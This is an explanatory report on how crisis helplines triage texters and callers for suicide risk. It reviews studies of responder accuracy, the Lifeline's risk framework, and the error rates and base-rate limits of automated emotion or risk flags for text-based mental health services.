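# Crisis helplines as a precedent for AI triage in text-based mental health care: error rates, escalation and emotion flags

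## How helplines sort contacts and what an automated flag would change

A crisis helpline is a free service that lets people in distress phone, text or message a trained responder, usually at any hour. The US national service is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centers that adopted its three-digit number in July 2022. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, counts about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats to the network up to September 2025. About two thirds were calls, but monthly texts grew by roughly 260% over the period. Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit founded in 2013, works only in writing, as do Shout in the United Kingdom and krisenchat in Germany.

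No helpline can give everyone its full attention at once, so each has to triage, or decide who gets attention first and what kind of help each person gets. Some services already let software make part of that decision, and some developers want to base it on the emotion that software infers from a message. Helplines are the natural precedent for such tools because they have sorted people by a voice or a few typed lines for decades, but it is much less clear how much of their experience carries over.

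### One text conversation, from first message to follow-up

The first message to Crisis Text Line can be anything, even just a keyword from an advertisement, such as HOME. Crisis Text Line's *Reach a Volunteer Crisis Counselor* reproduces the two automated replies that follow, which link to the terms of service and ask what is on the texter's mind. The texter in that sample answers that they just need someone to talk to. The system accepts only 160 characters per message, according to Crisis Text Line's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the person or program sorting the queue at this point has very little information.

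While the texter waits, an algorithm ranks the queue by severity, according to an interview with Nancy Lublin, the organization's founder and then its chief executive (Tri States Public Radio, *What We've Learned From The Data On Crisis Counseling Via Text Message*). *Crisis counseling via text* (Counseling Today, 2021) reports that supervisors also sort the queue, assigning the texters with the greatest need at once and leaving the rest for the next free responder (the volunteer or paid worker who handles the conversation). The wait is usually under five minutes but longer on busy nights.

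The responder starts with an introduction and open questions, then asks about suicide once there is some rapport. Lublin put the best moment between the 8th and the 20th message, and since 2019 the organization has aimed to ask everyone. According to the 988 Lifeline's page for texters, its counselors instead ask whether the person is safe right after saying hello.

If a texter reports thoughts of suicide, the responder asks about a plan, the means and a time frame. The responder uses the answers to judge whether the texter is at imminent risk, meaning likely to seriously harm or kill themselves soon unless someone acts. The cutoff for "soon" varies. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* sets it at 24 hours, while the organization's figures for 2020, as quoted in Counseling Today, include people who wanted to make an attempt within 48 hours.

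Throughout, a supervisor watches the conversation alongside two to 19 others on the same screen. When the danger looks immediate, the responder and supervisor first try to agree a safety plan with the texter. If that fails, the supervisor, who can see the texter's phone number when the volunteer cannot, may call the emergency services. Passing a conversation to a supervisor, clinician, relative or emergency service is called escalation, and sending police or an ambulance without the person's agreement is called active rescue. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (LaForge, Teo and colleagues, 2026) puts emergency responses of any kind at fewer than 1% of Crisis Text Line's conversations.

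Most conversations last 15 to 45 minutes. The texter gets an optional survey, and the responder fills in a form that includes the level of risk. For many texters the contact ends there. The Veterans Crisis Line, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, can follow up after the conversation. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025) describes letters, calls from peers, and coordinators at veterans' hospitals who reassess people and arrange further care within three business days.

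### Who goes first, and who gets what

"Triage" on a text helpline covers two decisions. The first is the order in which texters are served, which is set by the queue before any human has exchanged a word with them. The second is the kind of help they get, which a person decides later, after asking questions. An automated flag could inform either decision, but the consequences of a mistake are very different. If software wrongly moves someone to the front of the queue, other people wait a bit longer and the responder probably discovers the error within a few messages. If the same flag wrongly triggers an emergency call, police may be at the texter's door before anyone discovers the error.

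Ranking contacts by danger also helps only where people have to wait. The Veterans Crisis Line answers calls in 9.3 seconds on average, so ranking its callers could gain almost nothing. Texts to 988 can wait much longer, and GAO found monthly averages from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. Yet the routing rules in GAO's report use only the texter's area code, the service they chose and how long they have waited (after five minutes without an answer, an English-language text goes to a national backup pool). None of these measures danger. Adding a risk flag to such a system would introduce a new basis for deciding who goes first, which is a bigger step than improving an existing one.

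The Veterans Crisis Line's phone system already flags some callers as "customers with complex needs", mainly people who call very often or abuse the staff. The flag can send a caller to a specialist unit, and for some callers it adds a wait of 10 or 30 minutes first. A team of former responders decides who gets the flag. The team must also review each of the delayed callers weekly, and GAO found that it did 89% of those reviews on time. The flag is based on past behavior, not on feelings or suicide risk. It is still reasonable to ask that an automated flag, like this one, have someone who is responsible for it and must keep justifying its use.

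### Who answers

Most of the people making these judgements are not clinicians. Crisis Text Line's volunteers train for a little over 30 hours and commit to 200 hours of service. Their supervisors have a master's degree in a relevant field or comparable crisis experience. Shout's volunteers train for 25 hours and can practice on an AI conversation simulator, according to *Supporting one million people through the power of text*, by Mental Health Innovations, the charity that runs Shout. Volunteers at krisenchat already have a background in health or social work, and when someone is in acute danger they call an on-call team that includes doctors and psychotherapists, as *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* explains. The Veterans Crisis Line has more than 1,000 paid staff, who train in a classroom and then on live calls observed by an experienced colleague. Those who handle text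 and chat take extra courses.

Counselor training varies widely across American crisis centers, inside and outside the 988 network. Fichter (2024), in *Study Report*, surveyed 47 counselors from 20 centers, recruited through social media and LinkedIn. The sample can't support national percentages, but it does show some of the variation. Five counselors had trained for four days or less, 14 for one to two weeks (eight of whom serve on 988), and others for months. Some took their first shift without having heard a real call or read a real chat.

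More training may not fix risk assessment in particular. *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*, the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary of a 2013 study, reports that counselors who had taken a well-known suicide-intervention workshop were no more thorough than their colleagues in asking about past attempts or current plans. Trained responders therefore don't set a single fixed standard for judging a machine.

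### What text leaves out

A responder on the phone can hear crying or traffic, but a responder on text has only the words and the gaps between them. Ana Reyes, who manages clinical supervision at Crisis Text Line, told Counseling Today that in person a counselor's face responds to sadness, whereas in text "my words have to be that mirror". Six of the nine professionals in *Exploring Mental Health Professionals’ Perspectives of Text-Based Online Counseling Effectiveness* described difficulties in assessing young people by text alone, chiefly that it takes longer. Lublin saw an advantage in not hearing the texter's voice, because it gives the responder less to be biased about. That is plausible, but the evidence offered in the interview was the diversity of the texters, which does not measure bias.

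LaForge and colleagues interviewed 39 young adults in Oregon who had had suicidal thoughts, including 26 users of crisis text services. Participants valued being able to reflect on a reply and revise it before sending. This is good for texters, but it makes their raw emotion harder to infer because the software receives only the revised message.

When a texter stops replying, the silence may be harmless or a sign of immediate danger. Shout asks its volunteers to check in after a few minutes without a reply, and demand limits most conversations to 45 to 60 minutes. Shout's *Case study 1* quotes a texter who was away from the phone for about 20 minutes and came back to a closed case, having assumed the service would work like texting a friend. Fichter notes that centers may send help without consent when someone with an immediate plan goes quiet. Both silences look the same to the responder,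 and an automated flag would have no extra information to tell them apart.

Text responders also often divide their attention between conversations. Veterans Crisis Line staff take calls one at a time but are expected to handle up to two texts or chats at once. In a GAO survey that about half of responders answered, 47% of those on chat said they often or always did so. Overlapping texts got a first reply after about a minute on average, compared with less than 30 seconds for other texts, and people abandoned 5% of overlapping chats before anyone answered, compared with 2% of other chats. Among chat responders, 43% said their workload could make it hard to stay attuned to a person's needs and keep them safe, compared with 31% of phone responders. This seems to me the best practical case for some kind of automated help, since software could keep monitoring one conversation while the responder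 is busy with another.

### Two kinds of flag, three places to put one

An emotion flag is a mark that software puts on a message or conversation when it infers a feeling such as despair or agitation. A risk flag is the same kind of mark for inferred suicidal thoughts, plans or acts. Helplines separate the two more than proposals for emotion-based triage do. Crisis Text Line encourages its responders to name feelings constantly so that texters feel heard, but imminent risk is judged by desire, plan, means and time frame. Lublin also remarked that 100% of the people who text are unhappy, and a flag that applies to everyone in a queue cannot be used to decide who is answered first.

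The effect of an automated flag depends on the type of service. On a crisis line, a human will soon read the conversation anyway and will probably ask about suicide, so the flag mostly affects how soon this happens, and the human has another chance to identify someone the flag misses. In an online therapy service, where clients write to a therapist between appointments, a message may go unread for hours, and a flag could determine whether anyone reads it that night.

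A general chatbot has no human responder, so a flag has to trigger the next step itself, such as showing a helpline number or messaging a relative. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. OpenAI added a ChatGPT feature in 2026 to connect users at risk of suicide with someone they trust. In *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, Chatterjee (2026) warns that the feature may be hard for a person in crisis to set up.

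### Counting the errors

An automated flag can miss someone who is at risk (a false negative) or raise a false alarm about someone who is not (a false positive). Crisis Text Line's earliest system, a list of 50 words, made both errors. It flagged the message "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" because of one word in it, and it missed a texter who was on the way to attempt suicide but used none of the 50 words.

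Four rates describe how often such things happen:

- Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the flag identifies.
- Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it correctly leaves alone.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right.
- The base rate is how common the thing sought is in the first place.

For imminent risk the base rate is low, even on a crisis line. Crisis Text Line counted 26,629 such conversations out of 1.4 million in 2020, or about 1.9%. Round that to 2% and take 10,000 conversations, with a flag that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

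| | At imminent risk | Not at imminent risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag raised | 180 | 980 (false alarms) | 1,160 |
| No flag | 20 (misses) | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The flag finds 180 of the 200 people, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,800, or 980 people. Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are therefore right, a precision of about 16%. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem, because the flag is correct in 90% of conversations, and software that never flagged anyone would be correct in 98%.

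With the same sensitivity and specificity, the share of flags that are right depends on how common the flagged problem is. Mental Health Innovations' *About Shout* reports that 38% of Shout's users have suicidal thoughts. Among 10,000 users, a flag for suicidal thoughts would find 3,420 of the 3,800 who have them and raise 620 false alarms, so about 85% of its flags would be right. If 10 in 10,000 conversations with a general chatbot involved imminent risk (an invented figure, for illustration), a flag for that risk would find nine of the 10 and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right.

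Whether 16% is tolerable depends on how the flag is used. It might be fine for ordering a queue, where the errors would mean that 980 people get an answer sooner than they need and those behind them wait longer. It would be indefensible as grounds for 1,160 emergency calls. The developer can reduce either false flags or missed cases by moving the threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag, but this increases the other kind of error. The table also depends on knowing which 200 people are at risk. In practice, that is someone's judgment, usually that of a responder who has 30 hours' training and is handling another chat at the same time.

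Helplines could therefore serve as a precedent in two ways. Their results might justify an automated flag, if they show that sorting people based on a few typed lines works and does more good than harm. Or their error rates and rules might only set the standard that a flag has to meet. Which parts of the helpline record can be used in either way, and for which of the three settings?

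## Choosing what to flag: distress, suicidal thoughts or immediate danger

Before anyone can count a flag's errors, its developer has to decide whether it should detect distress, suicidal thoughts, or signs that someone is about to act on those thoughts. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which later became 988, faced a similar decision in 2007, after researchers had found that American crisis centers assessed risk unevenly. A committee of suicide researchers and crisis-center directors wrote a common standard, and Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues explained the reasoning behind it in *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (2007).

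### The Lifeline's four facets of risk

The standard divides a caller's risk into four facets:

- Desire is the wish to die or not to carry on. The committee also put here the states that feed that wish, such as psychological pain, hopelessness, loneliness, feeling trapped and believing oneself a burden on others.
- Capability is whether the person could go through with it. Fear holds many people back, so this facet includes past attempts, intoxication, violence toward others, the loss of someone to suicide, lack of sleep, extreme rage and agitation, as well as access to means.
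- Intent shows in an attempt already under way, a plan, preparations, or a plain statement that the person means to die.
- Buffers are whatever ties the person to life, including company, plans for the future, beliefs, mixed feelings about dying, and a working connection with the responder.

How worried the responder should be depends on the combination:

| What is present | Level of concern |
|---|---|
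| Desire alone | Usually low |
| Capability, intent or both, without desire | Moderate if buffers are strong, more serious if they are weak |
| Desire with either capability or intent | Moderate if buffers are strong, high if they are weak |
| Desire, capability and intent | High, whatever the buffers |

The committee drew on earlier research and on centers' existing questionnaires, many of which left out intent. It had good reasons for each facet, but Joiner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested the framework as a whole. The *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) has since replaced the 2007 document, and its companion guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, keeps the four facets. Counselors must ask everyone about suicidal thoughts in the past few days and about any self-harm that day, ideally within five minutes or five to seven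 messages. Anyone who has had such thoughts then gets a fuller assessment.

### Why distress says little about danger

Joiner and colleagues argue that suicidal desire is "not, by itself, very telling" about risk, and that high distress is about equally uninformative, because both are so common among helpline callers. These signs don't separate callers who may be in immediate danger from the many who feel terrible but will not act, though either should prompt more questions and perhaps a quick referral.

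Later research mostly supports them. Hayward, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, recorded suicidal thoughts in 76% of emergency presentations to a Scottish psychiatric service. Only two deaths by suicide followed among all 3,045 presentations and referrals in the study period. That is far too few to measure how strongly suicidal thoughts and suicide are linked, but the findings show how many people a service would have to treat as emergencies if suicidal thoughts alone were enough.

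A suicide plan seems to be a stronger warning sign of later suicide than a wish to die. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies. Having a plan multiplied the odds of later suicide by 8.5 in the four studies that recorded plans, and a wish to die multiplied them by 3.0 in the two that recorded one. Those are few studies, and many people in the wider analysis were followed for years, so the figures are of little use for judging risk over the next few hours.

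Daray, Grendas and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts*, found a similar gradient on the Columbia scale, a widely used questionnaire that grades suicidal thoughts from 1 (a wish to be dead) to 5 (intent with a plan). Each extra point multiplied the odds of a later non-fatal attempt by 1.46. If that multiplier holds across the scale, someone who scores 5 has about 4.5 times the odds of someone who scores 1.

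In a follow-up of suicidal hotline callers that Joiner and colleagues cite, the callers' hopelessness and psychological pain continued to ease in the weeks after the call, but their intent to die did not. Intent at the end of the call was also the only significant independent predictor of whether they were suicidal later. Software that tracked these callers' emotions would have shown them improving even though their intent to die, the more important measure, had not eased.

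An emotion flag would therefore mostly measure desire, the least informative facet on its own. The exceptions are rage and agitation, which the standard lists under capability. A flag for agitation is a more plausible measure of danger than a flag for sadness, and merging the two into a single "negative emotion" score loses that distinction.

### When emotion and danger come apart

Crisis Text Line has published paraphrased messages that show the problem. Its old keyword list missed "I am walking towards the bridge", a sentence with no emotion word in it. The list did flag texters who were grieving for a friend who had died by suicide, which the organization counts as false alarms. Sorting messages by emotion and by danger gives four cases (the question about cost is invented):

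| | Low immediate danger | High immediate danger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong emotion in the words | A texter lost a friend to suicide two months ago and can't get over it | "I'm so depressed and just want to take my life" |
| Little emotion in the words | A texter asks whether the service is free | "I am walking towards the bridge" |

An emotion flag would misclassify the grieving texter and the bridge message. Both an emotion flag and a risk flag would catch the depressed texter, who mentions suicide outright. An emotion flag helps more than a risk flag only when a person is in danger, sounds upset and doesn't mention suicide.

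Two of these cases are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. The Lifeline standard counts losing someone to suicide as a risk factor, so a responder should still ask the grieving texter about suicide. A modern language model might well label the bridge message "despair", but it would first have to work out what walking towards a bridge probably means, and it could then report the danger directly.

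How much this matters depends on how many people fall into each cell. Suppose, for illustration, that strong emotion shows in the messages of 80% of texters at imminent risk and 60% of everyone else. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, 200 of them with texters at imminent risk, an emotion flag would pick out 160 of those 200 and 5,880 of the others. About 2.6% of its flags would be correct, compared with 2% if conversations were picked at random.

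### How software infers emotion from text

The crudest method is to count emotion words from a list. A trained classifier learns from thousands of messages that people have labeled with emotions, adjusting until its output matches their labels. It then scores each new message for each emotion and flags the message if a score passes a threshold. A large language model doesn't need this training to answer a question about what the writer feels, but developers can also train it further on labeled examples.

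All of these methods are usually judged against other people's guesses at what the writer felt, and those guesses differ. For GoEmotions, a public collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments that Google researchers released in 2020, raters chose from 27 emotions plus "neutral". At least two raters chose the same label for 94% of the comments, but three or more did so for only 31%. Raters should agree more easily on broader categories such as "negative", but those are less useful for deciding what to do next.

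Text also leaves out much of the evidence that speech provides. In *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a hotline caller who said "I was forced to move out of the school dorm". The words alone could be a neutral remark about housing, but on the recording the caller's voice trembles and they are obviously sobbing.

Chiba and colleagues also tested how well a language model could use such cues without special training. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, call transcripts with written notes on the caller's voice and emotion, plus detailed instructions based on a clinical triage form. The model had to sort calls into no crisis, low crisis, and medium-to-high crisis. It classified 45.5% correctly, compared with 37% for always guessing the most common level. A much smaller model that the team had trained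 on labeled hotline calls reached 80.5%. Stronger general-purpose models have been released since and may score higher, but the gap suggests that developers shouldn't assume such a model can reliably judge the level of crisis from a description of someone's feelings.

### What happened when researchers tried it on hotline calls

Several teams have tested emotional or vocal signals against some measure of risk in recorded hotline phone calls. Because they studied speech, their results are only indirect evidence about typed messages.

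Chiba and colleagues tested what emotion adds to words, using 154 calls to a Chinese hotline that two experts had sorted into the three crisis levels. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged it over the three levels. The trained model scored 0.761 from the transcripts alone and 0.802 with the notes on voice and emotion. Scores varied by 0.06 to 0.09 between rounds of testing, so the improvement could easily be chance. When the team replaced the notes with the output of a dedicated emotion-recognition model, the score was 0.760, no better than with the words alone. They suspect that they had too few calls to train that version properly. Standard voice measurements without any words scored just 0.471, which suggests that most of the useful information was in what callers said.

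Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Feature Fusion for Emotion Analysis and Suicide Risk Differentiation*, looked at what callers did afterwards, which is a harder test. They first trained software to separate negative from non-negative speech, using 20,630 short, expert-labeled segments from 105 callers to a Beijing hotline. Three experts did the labeling. The software identified 88% of the negative segments but classified only 75% of all segments correctly. They then applied it to 46 other callers, 22 of whom showed suicidal behavior in the following year.

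Those 22 callers averaged 37 negative segments per call, compared with 30 for the other 24. Their emotions changed slightly more from one segment to the next, by 0.17 compared with 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither difference was statistically significant, although with 46 people the study could have missed a modest effect. Its abstract presents emotional fluctuation as a promising new signal, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that nobody could use either number to tell callers apart.

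Other researchers have predicted risk directly from voice, without first identifying an emotion. Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, started with 525 suicide-related calls to another Chinese hotline and kept the 164 in which the level of risk was clear. Low-risk callers had suicidal thoughts but no plan, while high-risk callers were preparing or carrying out a plan, or had recently made an attempt. Basic voice features classified 49% of clips correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. A larger set of features classified 75% correctly but missed 24% of the high-risk clips. The researchers had cut the clips by hand from moments when callers were talking about suicide, so the result can't show whether danger can be detected from the voice of a caller who hasn't mentioned it.

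Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer (2022), in *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers*, report a much more impressive number. They compared 77 Australian calls at imminent risk with 204 at low risk, cut the speech into slices of 40 milliseconds and classified 99.85% of the slices correctly. There are several reasons to doubt that this would hold up in service:

- The team had removed 236 moderate-risk calls, which are the ones a responder would most want help with.
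- Fifteen of the imminent-risk calls came from an emergency number and none of the low-risk calls did, so the software may partly have learned to recognize the phone line.
- In another analysis of the same recordings, voice measures explained only 12% of the variation in risk, which is hard to square with near-perfect classification.

Su and colleagues add that the Australian team never tried the model on an independent set of calls.

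### People who deny suicidal thoughts

The best argument for an emotion flag is that many people in danger never mention suicide, so software that looks for suicidal statements will miss them. In the studies McHugh and colleagues pooled, only 41% of the people who later died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. Outside psychiatric services, the figure was 22%.

Some of the others may have had no such thoughts at the time, but denial is also common. Obegi (2021), in *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation*, reviewed 22 papers without pooling their results. About half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the previous week or month, as had about 30% of those who made an attempt. A meta-analysis by Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, covers 94 studies and more than a million people. It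 estimates that 46% had told anyone about their suicidal thoughts or behavior, with a lower share among those who died.

In *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, Berman examined the records of 157 patients who died by suicide. Two thirds had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked, and half of those died within two days. Clinicians had noted anxiety or agitation in most of the 157, and the patients who denied suicidal thoughts looked much like those who admitted them, so these emotions might have signalled risk that patients denied. The findings challenge relying on what people say, and they come from a co-author of the Lifeline standard. But the study has no comparison group of patients who survived. If most of those patients were also anxious or agitated, a flag for those states would have picked out most patients, whether or not they died by suicide.

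Galynker, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, propose a psychiatric diagnosis for the state of mind just before a suicide attempt. Its core is "frantic hopelessness", an urgent need to escape a situation that seems unbearable and inescapable. The diagnosis also requires at least one symptom from each of four groups: disturbed mood, loss of control over thoughts, overarousal and social withdrawal. They deliberately leave suicidal thoughts out of the criteria, because patients may hide them and because they can appear as little as 15 minutes before an attempt. If they are right, the Lifeline committee was too quick to group acute distress with ordinary misery.

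*Prospective Risk and Protective Factors for Suicide Attempts Among Black Adolescents* independently supports part of this. It followed young people for six months after an emergency department visit. Hopelessness, agitation and anxiety all predicted a suicide attempt, and hopelessness raised the odds at least fivefold. But recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts did too, and six months is a long time for a service that must decide whom to answer first.

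The syndrome itself would make a poor basis for sorting a queue. In an international survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, which Galynker and colleagues cite, 14.1% of American participants scored above its cutoff. These people had not contacted a crisis line, and almost none of them can have been about to attempt suicide. Specialists also disagree about whether such a state can be defined without suicidal intent. According to *Symptoms of the suicide crisis syndrome and associated risk factors*, a rival proposal called acute suicidal affective disturbance makes intent a key feature. A responder would also normally have to ask about several of the symptoms, such as insomnia and withdrawal from friends, because few people will volunteer them in the first 160 characters.

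Letting people answer in writing may be a simpler way to reach those who deny suicidal thoughts. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021) describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them on the phone less than 24 hours later, though some may have felt better by then. Obegi told the magazine that patients fear shame and hospitalization, and also blamed the way professionals ask. Hallford and colleagues also found that people disclosed more in writing online than in speech. Text helplines already have this advantage, and their users, unlike patients at routine appointments, have chosen to ask for help. The denial figures from clinics therefore probably overstate how many texters would hide suicidal thoughts when asked directly, although none of these studies measured this.

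On a crisis line, an emotion flag might help mostly in the few minutes before the helpline worker asks about suicide. It could help for much longer in online therapy, where nobody is there to ask.

### Following a conversation and matching responders

Wang and colleagues propose software that shows hotline staff a caller's emotional state in real time so that staff can adjust their approach. Chiba and colleagues offer their system, which includes emotion notes, as support for triage and for planning staff time, with humans in charge.

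A sudden change seems more informative than a steady level. Even if nearly everyone in the queue is unhappy, a texter who was calm and is now frantic stands out from their own earlier messages, and a responder with two chats open might not notice. The Beijing result is evidence against this idea but is not conclusive. Wang and colleagues averaged the changes over a whole call and compared them with behavior over the next year, so they did not test whether one abrupt shift predicts danger in the next half hour. A shift toward calm is also hard to interpret. It may mean the conversation has helped, but some callers' pain eased while their intent persisted, so a calmer texter may still be in danger.

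Of the uses for emotion flags, matching people to responders depends least on emotion predicting suicide. A service might send a furious texter to someone experienced with anger, or keep the most agitated conversations away from a volunteer on their first shift. There is some reason to think a good match could matter, since the Lifeline standard counts connection with the responder as a buffer against suicide. None of the hotline studies above tried such matching. A service could test it fairly cheaply by assigning some texters by inferred emotion and others to the next free responder, then comparing how many in each group leave early or say the conversation helped.

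## How often trained responders miss or misjudge risk

The Lifeline's four facets help only if the responder asks about them. Responders can fail by never asking about suicide, or by asking and then misreading the answer. Researchers can count how often responders don't ask by listening to calls. Misreadings are harder to count because researchers also need to know how suicidal the caller was, and often their only evidence is what the caller tells an interviewer weeks later. Helpline research therefore has much better evidence on how often responders fail to ask than on how often they misjudge risk.

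### How often responders ask

For *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention*, Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues (2007) listened silently to 2,611 calls to 14 American crisis centers. Their figures on risk questions, which Joiner and colleagues reproduce, cover 1,431 crisis calls. Responders never asked about suicide in 723 of those calls, just over half. This is the largest count of unasked questions, and it was one reason the Lifeline wrote its standard.

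Even when suicide came up, responders often failed to ask follow-up questions. Joiner and colleagues counted 474 callers who were asked about suicide or reported suicidal thoughts, and in 46% of those calls the responder asked nothing about means. In 159 calls, the responder knew that the caller was considering suicide and had decided how, but asked only 30 of those callers (19%) whether an attempt was already under way. Responders asked just 104 callers about past attempts.

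If responders failed to ask 723 of 1,431 callers, 708 remain, but Joiner and colleagues count only 474 and don't explain the difference. This discrepancy doesn't affect the 19%, which is more worrying because these responders already had good reason to ask. Mishara's team judged that the assessments fell short of both the centers' own procedures and national accreditation guidelines. Joiner and colleagues add that mental health professionals and family doctors also often fail to assess suicide risk, so the problem isn't limited to volunteers.

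From 2007 the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline required its centers to ask every caller about suicide. In 2014 two raters from RAND, an American research institute, visited 10 California hotlines and listened to 241 calls. *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* (Acosta, Whitley and colleagues, 2017) reports that responders asked 69% of callers about current suicidal thoughts, 25% about recent thoughts and 21% about past attempts, although the Lifeline recommended asking every caller all three questions.

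The difference between about half and 69% may not reflect progress, because the two studies covered different centers and some of the California hotlines didn't belong to the Lifeline. The California responders also knew that someone might be listening, which probably made them more careful than usual. On the other hand, 13% of the calls came from people worried about somebody else, and in some of those a responder could reasonably skip asking about the caller's own suicidal thoughts.

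Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues (2016) found in *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines* that responders' compliance with the three questions varied considerably between centers. The share of callers at risk also varied, from 3% to 57%. The raters heard only 14 to 33 calls at each center, so 3% can only mean a single caller, and chance must explain some of the spread. Even so, callers who don't choose which center answers may be assessed much more or less thoroughly depending on where their call goes.

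Samaritans, a British volunteer helpline, also has a policy of asking about suicide at every contact. Coveney, Pollock and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,309 of its users online for *Callers' Experiences of Contacting a National Suicide Prevention Helpline*, and 59% recalled being asked at their last contact. More than a quarter said the volunteer hadn't asked, and the rest presumably couldn't remember. The 59% is a rough indication at best, because the respondents had volunteered for the survey, more than three quarters were women, and about one in 10 had last contacted Samaritans more than a year earlier.

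The survey provides rare data on written contacts. For most contact methods, around 70% of people recalled being asked about suicidal feelings, but for email only 50% did. Samaritans' own records suggest that email users had a greater need to be asked, since volunteers noted suicidal feelings in 43% of emails and 52% of text messages, compared with 20% of live conversations, most of them by phone. Some volunteers may not have asked because the person had already written "I want to die" in their first email. The survey can't separate those cases from real omissions.

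Few people seem to resent being asked about suicide. Only 6% of the reactions that Samaritans users reported were negative, though another quarter were embarrassment or surprise. The alternative to an automated flag that infers suicidal thoughts from someone's tone is to ask directly, which takes a few seconds and which most people tolerate.

All of these figures predate the switch to 988 in 2022. 988 Lifeline now tells responders to ask the question early, mainly so that they discover an attempt in progress before continuing the conversation, but this rule doesn't show whether responders follow it. Some centers may not know whether their own responders do. In Fichter's 2023 survey, some counselors described regular feedback from supervisors who had listened in, while others said their work was evaluated only rarely or very briefly.

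### What training changed

The best evidence on whether training makes responders more thorough comes from a randomized trial of ASIST, the suicide-intervention workshop mentioned earlier (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013). According to LivingWorks (2016), the company that sells the workshop, the researchers randomly assigned 17 Lifeline centers to training conditions, and raters who didn't know which responders had taken the workshop then assessed 1,507 calls from 2008 and 2009.

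By the end of their calls, people who spoke with ASIST-trained responders seemed less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful than those who spoke with other responders. The trained responders kept callers on the phone longer and talked with them more about their reasons for living, but were no more likely to show empathy or ask about risk. According to SPRC, the researchers concluded that both groups left out risk assessment too often. In a passage that LivingWorks quotes, they suggest that the centers' routine training already overlapped with the ASIST workshop, particularly on assessing risk. That could explain why the groups assessed risk similarly, but it doesn't explain why both so often failed to do it fully.

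LivingWorks adds that the amount of risk assessment in a call did not correlate significantly with how the caller felt at the end. The company has an interest in playing down a skill that its workshop didn't improve, but the claim is plausible. If it is right, user satisfaction is a poor way to judge a helpline or an emotion flag, because a caller can feel much better after a call in which the responder never found out about their suicide plan.

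### Suicidal callers whom staff rated as nonsuicidal

In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1*, Kalafat, Gould and colleagues (2007) followed up callers to eight American hotlines to find out how often staff wrongly judge callers not to be suicidal. Staff had coded 1,617 callers as in crisis but not suicidal, and the researchers interviewed 801 of them roughly three weeks after the call. Joiner and colleagues report that 52 of the 801 (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they phoned, and 27 of these said they had told the worker.

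The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, "nearly 12%", which also includes people who had suicidal thoughts only after the call. There must have been about 40 of them. Staff can't detect thoughts that haven't started, so 6.5% is the fairer measure of their error.

Of the callers whom staff cleared, 6.5% were in fact suicidal. This differs from the miss rate, which is the share of suicidal callers whom staff cleared. Calculating the miss rate also requires the number of suicidal callers whom staff correctly identified.

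*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports that staff at the eight hotlines assessed 1,085 other callers as suicidal during the same months, a count that might be used to estimate the miss rate. If all of those callers were suicidal, and the 6.5% also holds for the 816 cleared callers who had no follow-up interview, staff would have cleared about 105 suicidal callers and identified 1,085, a miss rate of about 9%.

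That calculation needs one more assumption, which is that suicidal and nonsuicidal callers entered the study in the same proportions as they phone hotlines. This is doubtful. Staff had rated 40% of the people in the two groups as suicidal, while only 21% of the callers in RAND's California study were thinking about killing themselves. The table keeps the 6.5% fixed and changes only the share of callers whom staff rate as suicidal, for every 1,000 people in crisis who call:

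| Share rated suicidal | Suicidal callers identified | Suicidal callers cleared | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 39 | 9% |
| 20% | 200 | 52 | 21% |
| 10% | 100 | 58 | 37% |

So the same finding is compatible with staff missing either one suicidal caller in 11 or more than one in three. The 6.5% could also be wrong. It would fall to 3.2% if none of the 816 people without an interview had been suicidal, and rise if some callers hid their suicidal thoughts from the interviewer as well as from the hotline. If staff had wrongly rated some of the 1,085 as suicidal, there would be fewer correct identifications, and the miss rate would be higher in every row.

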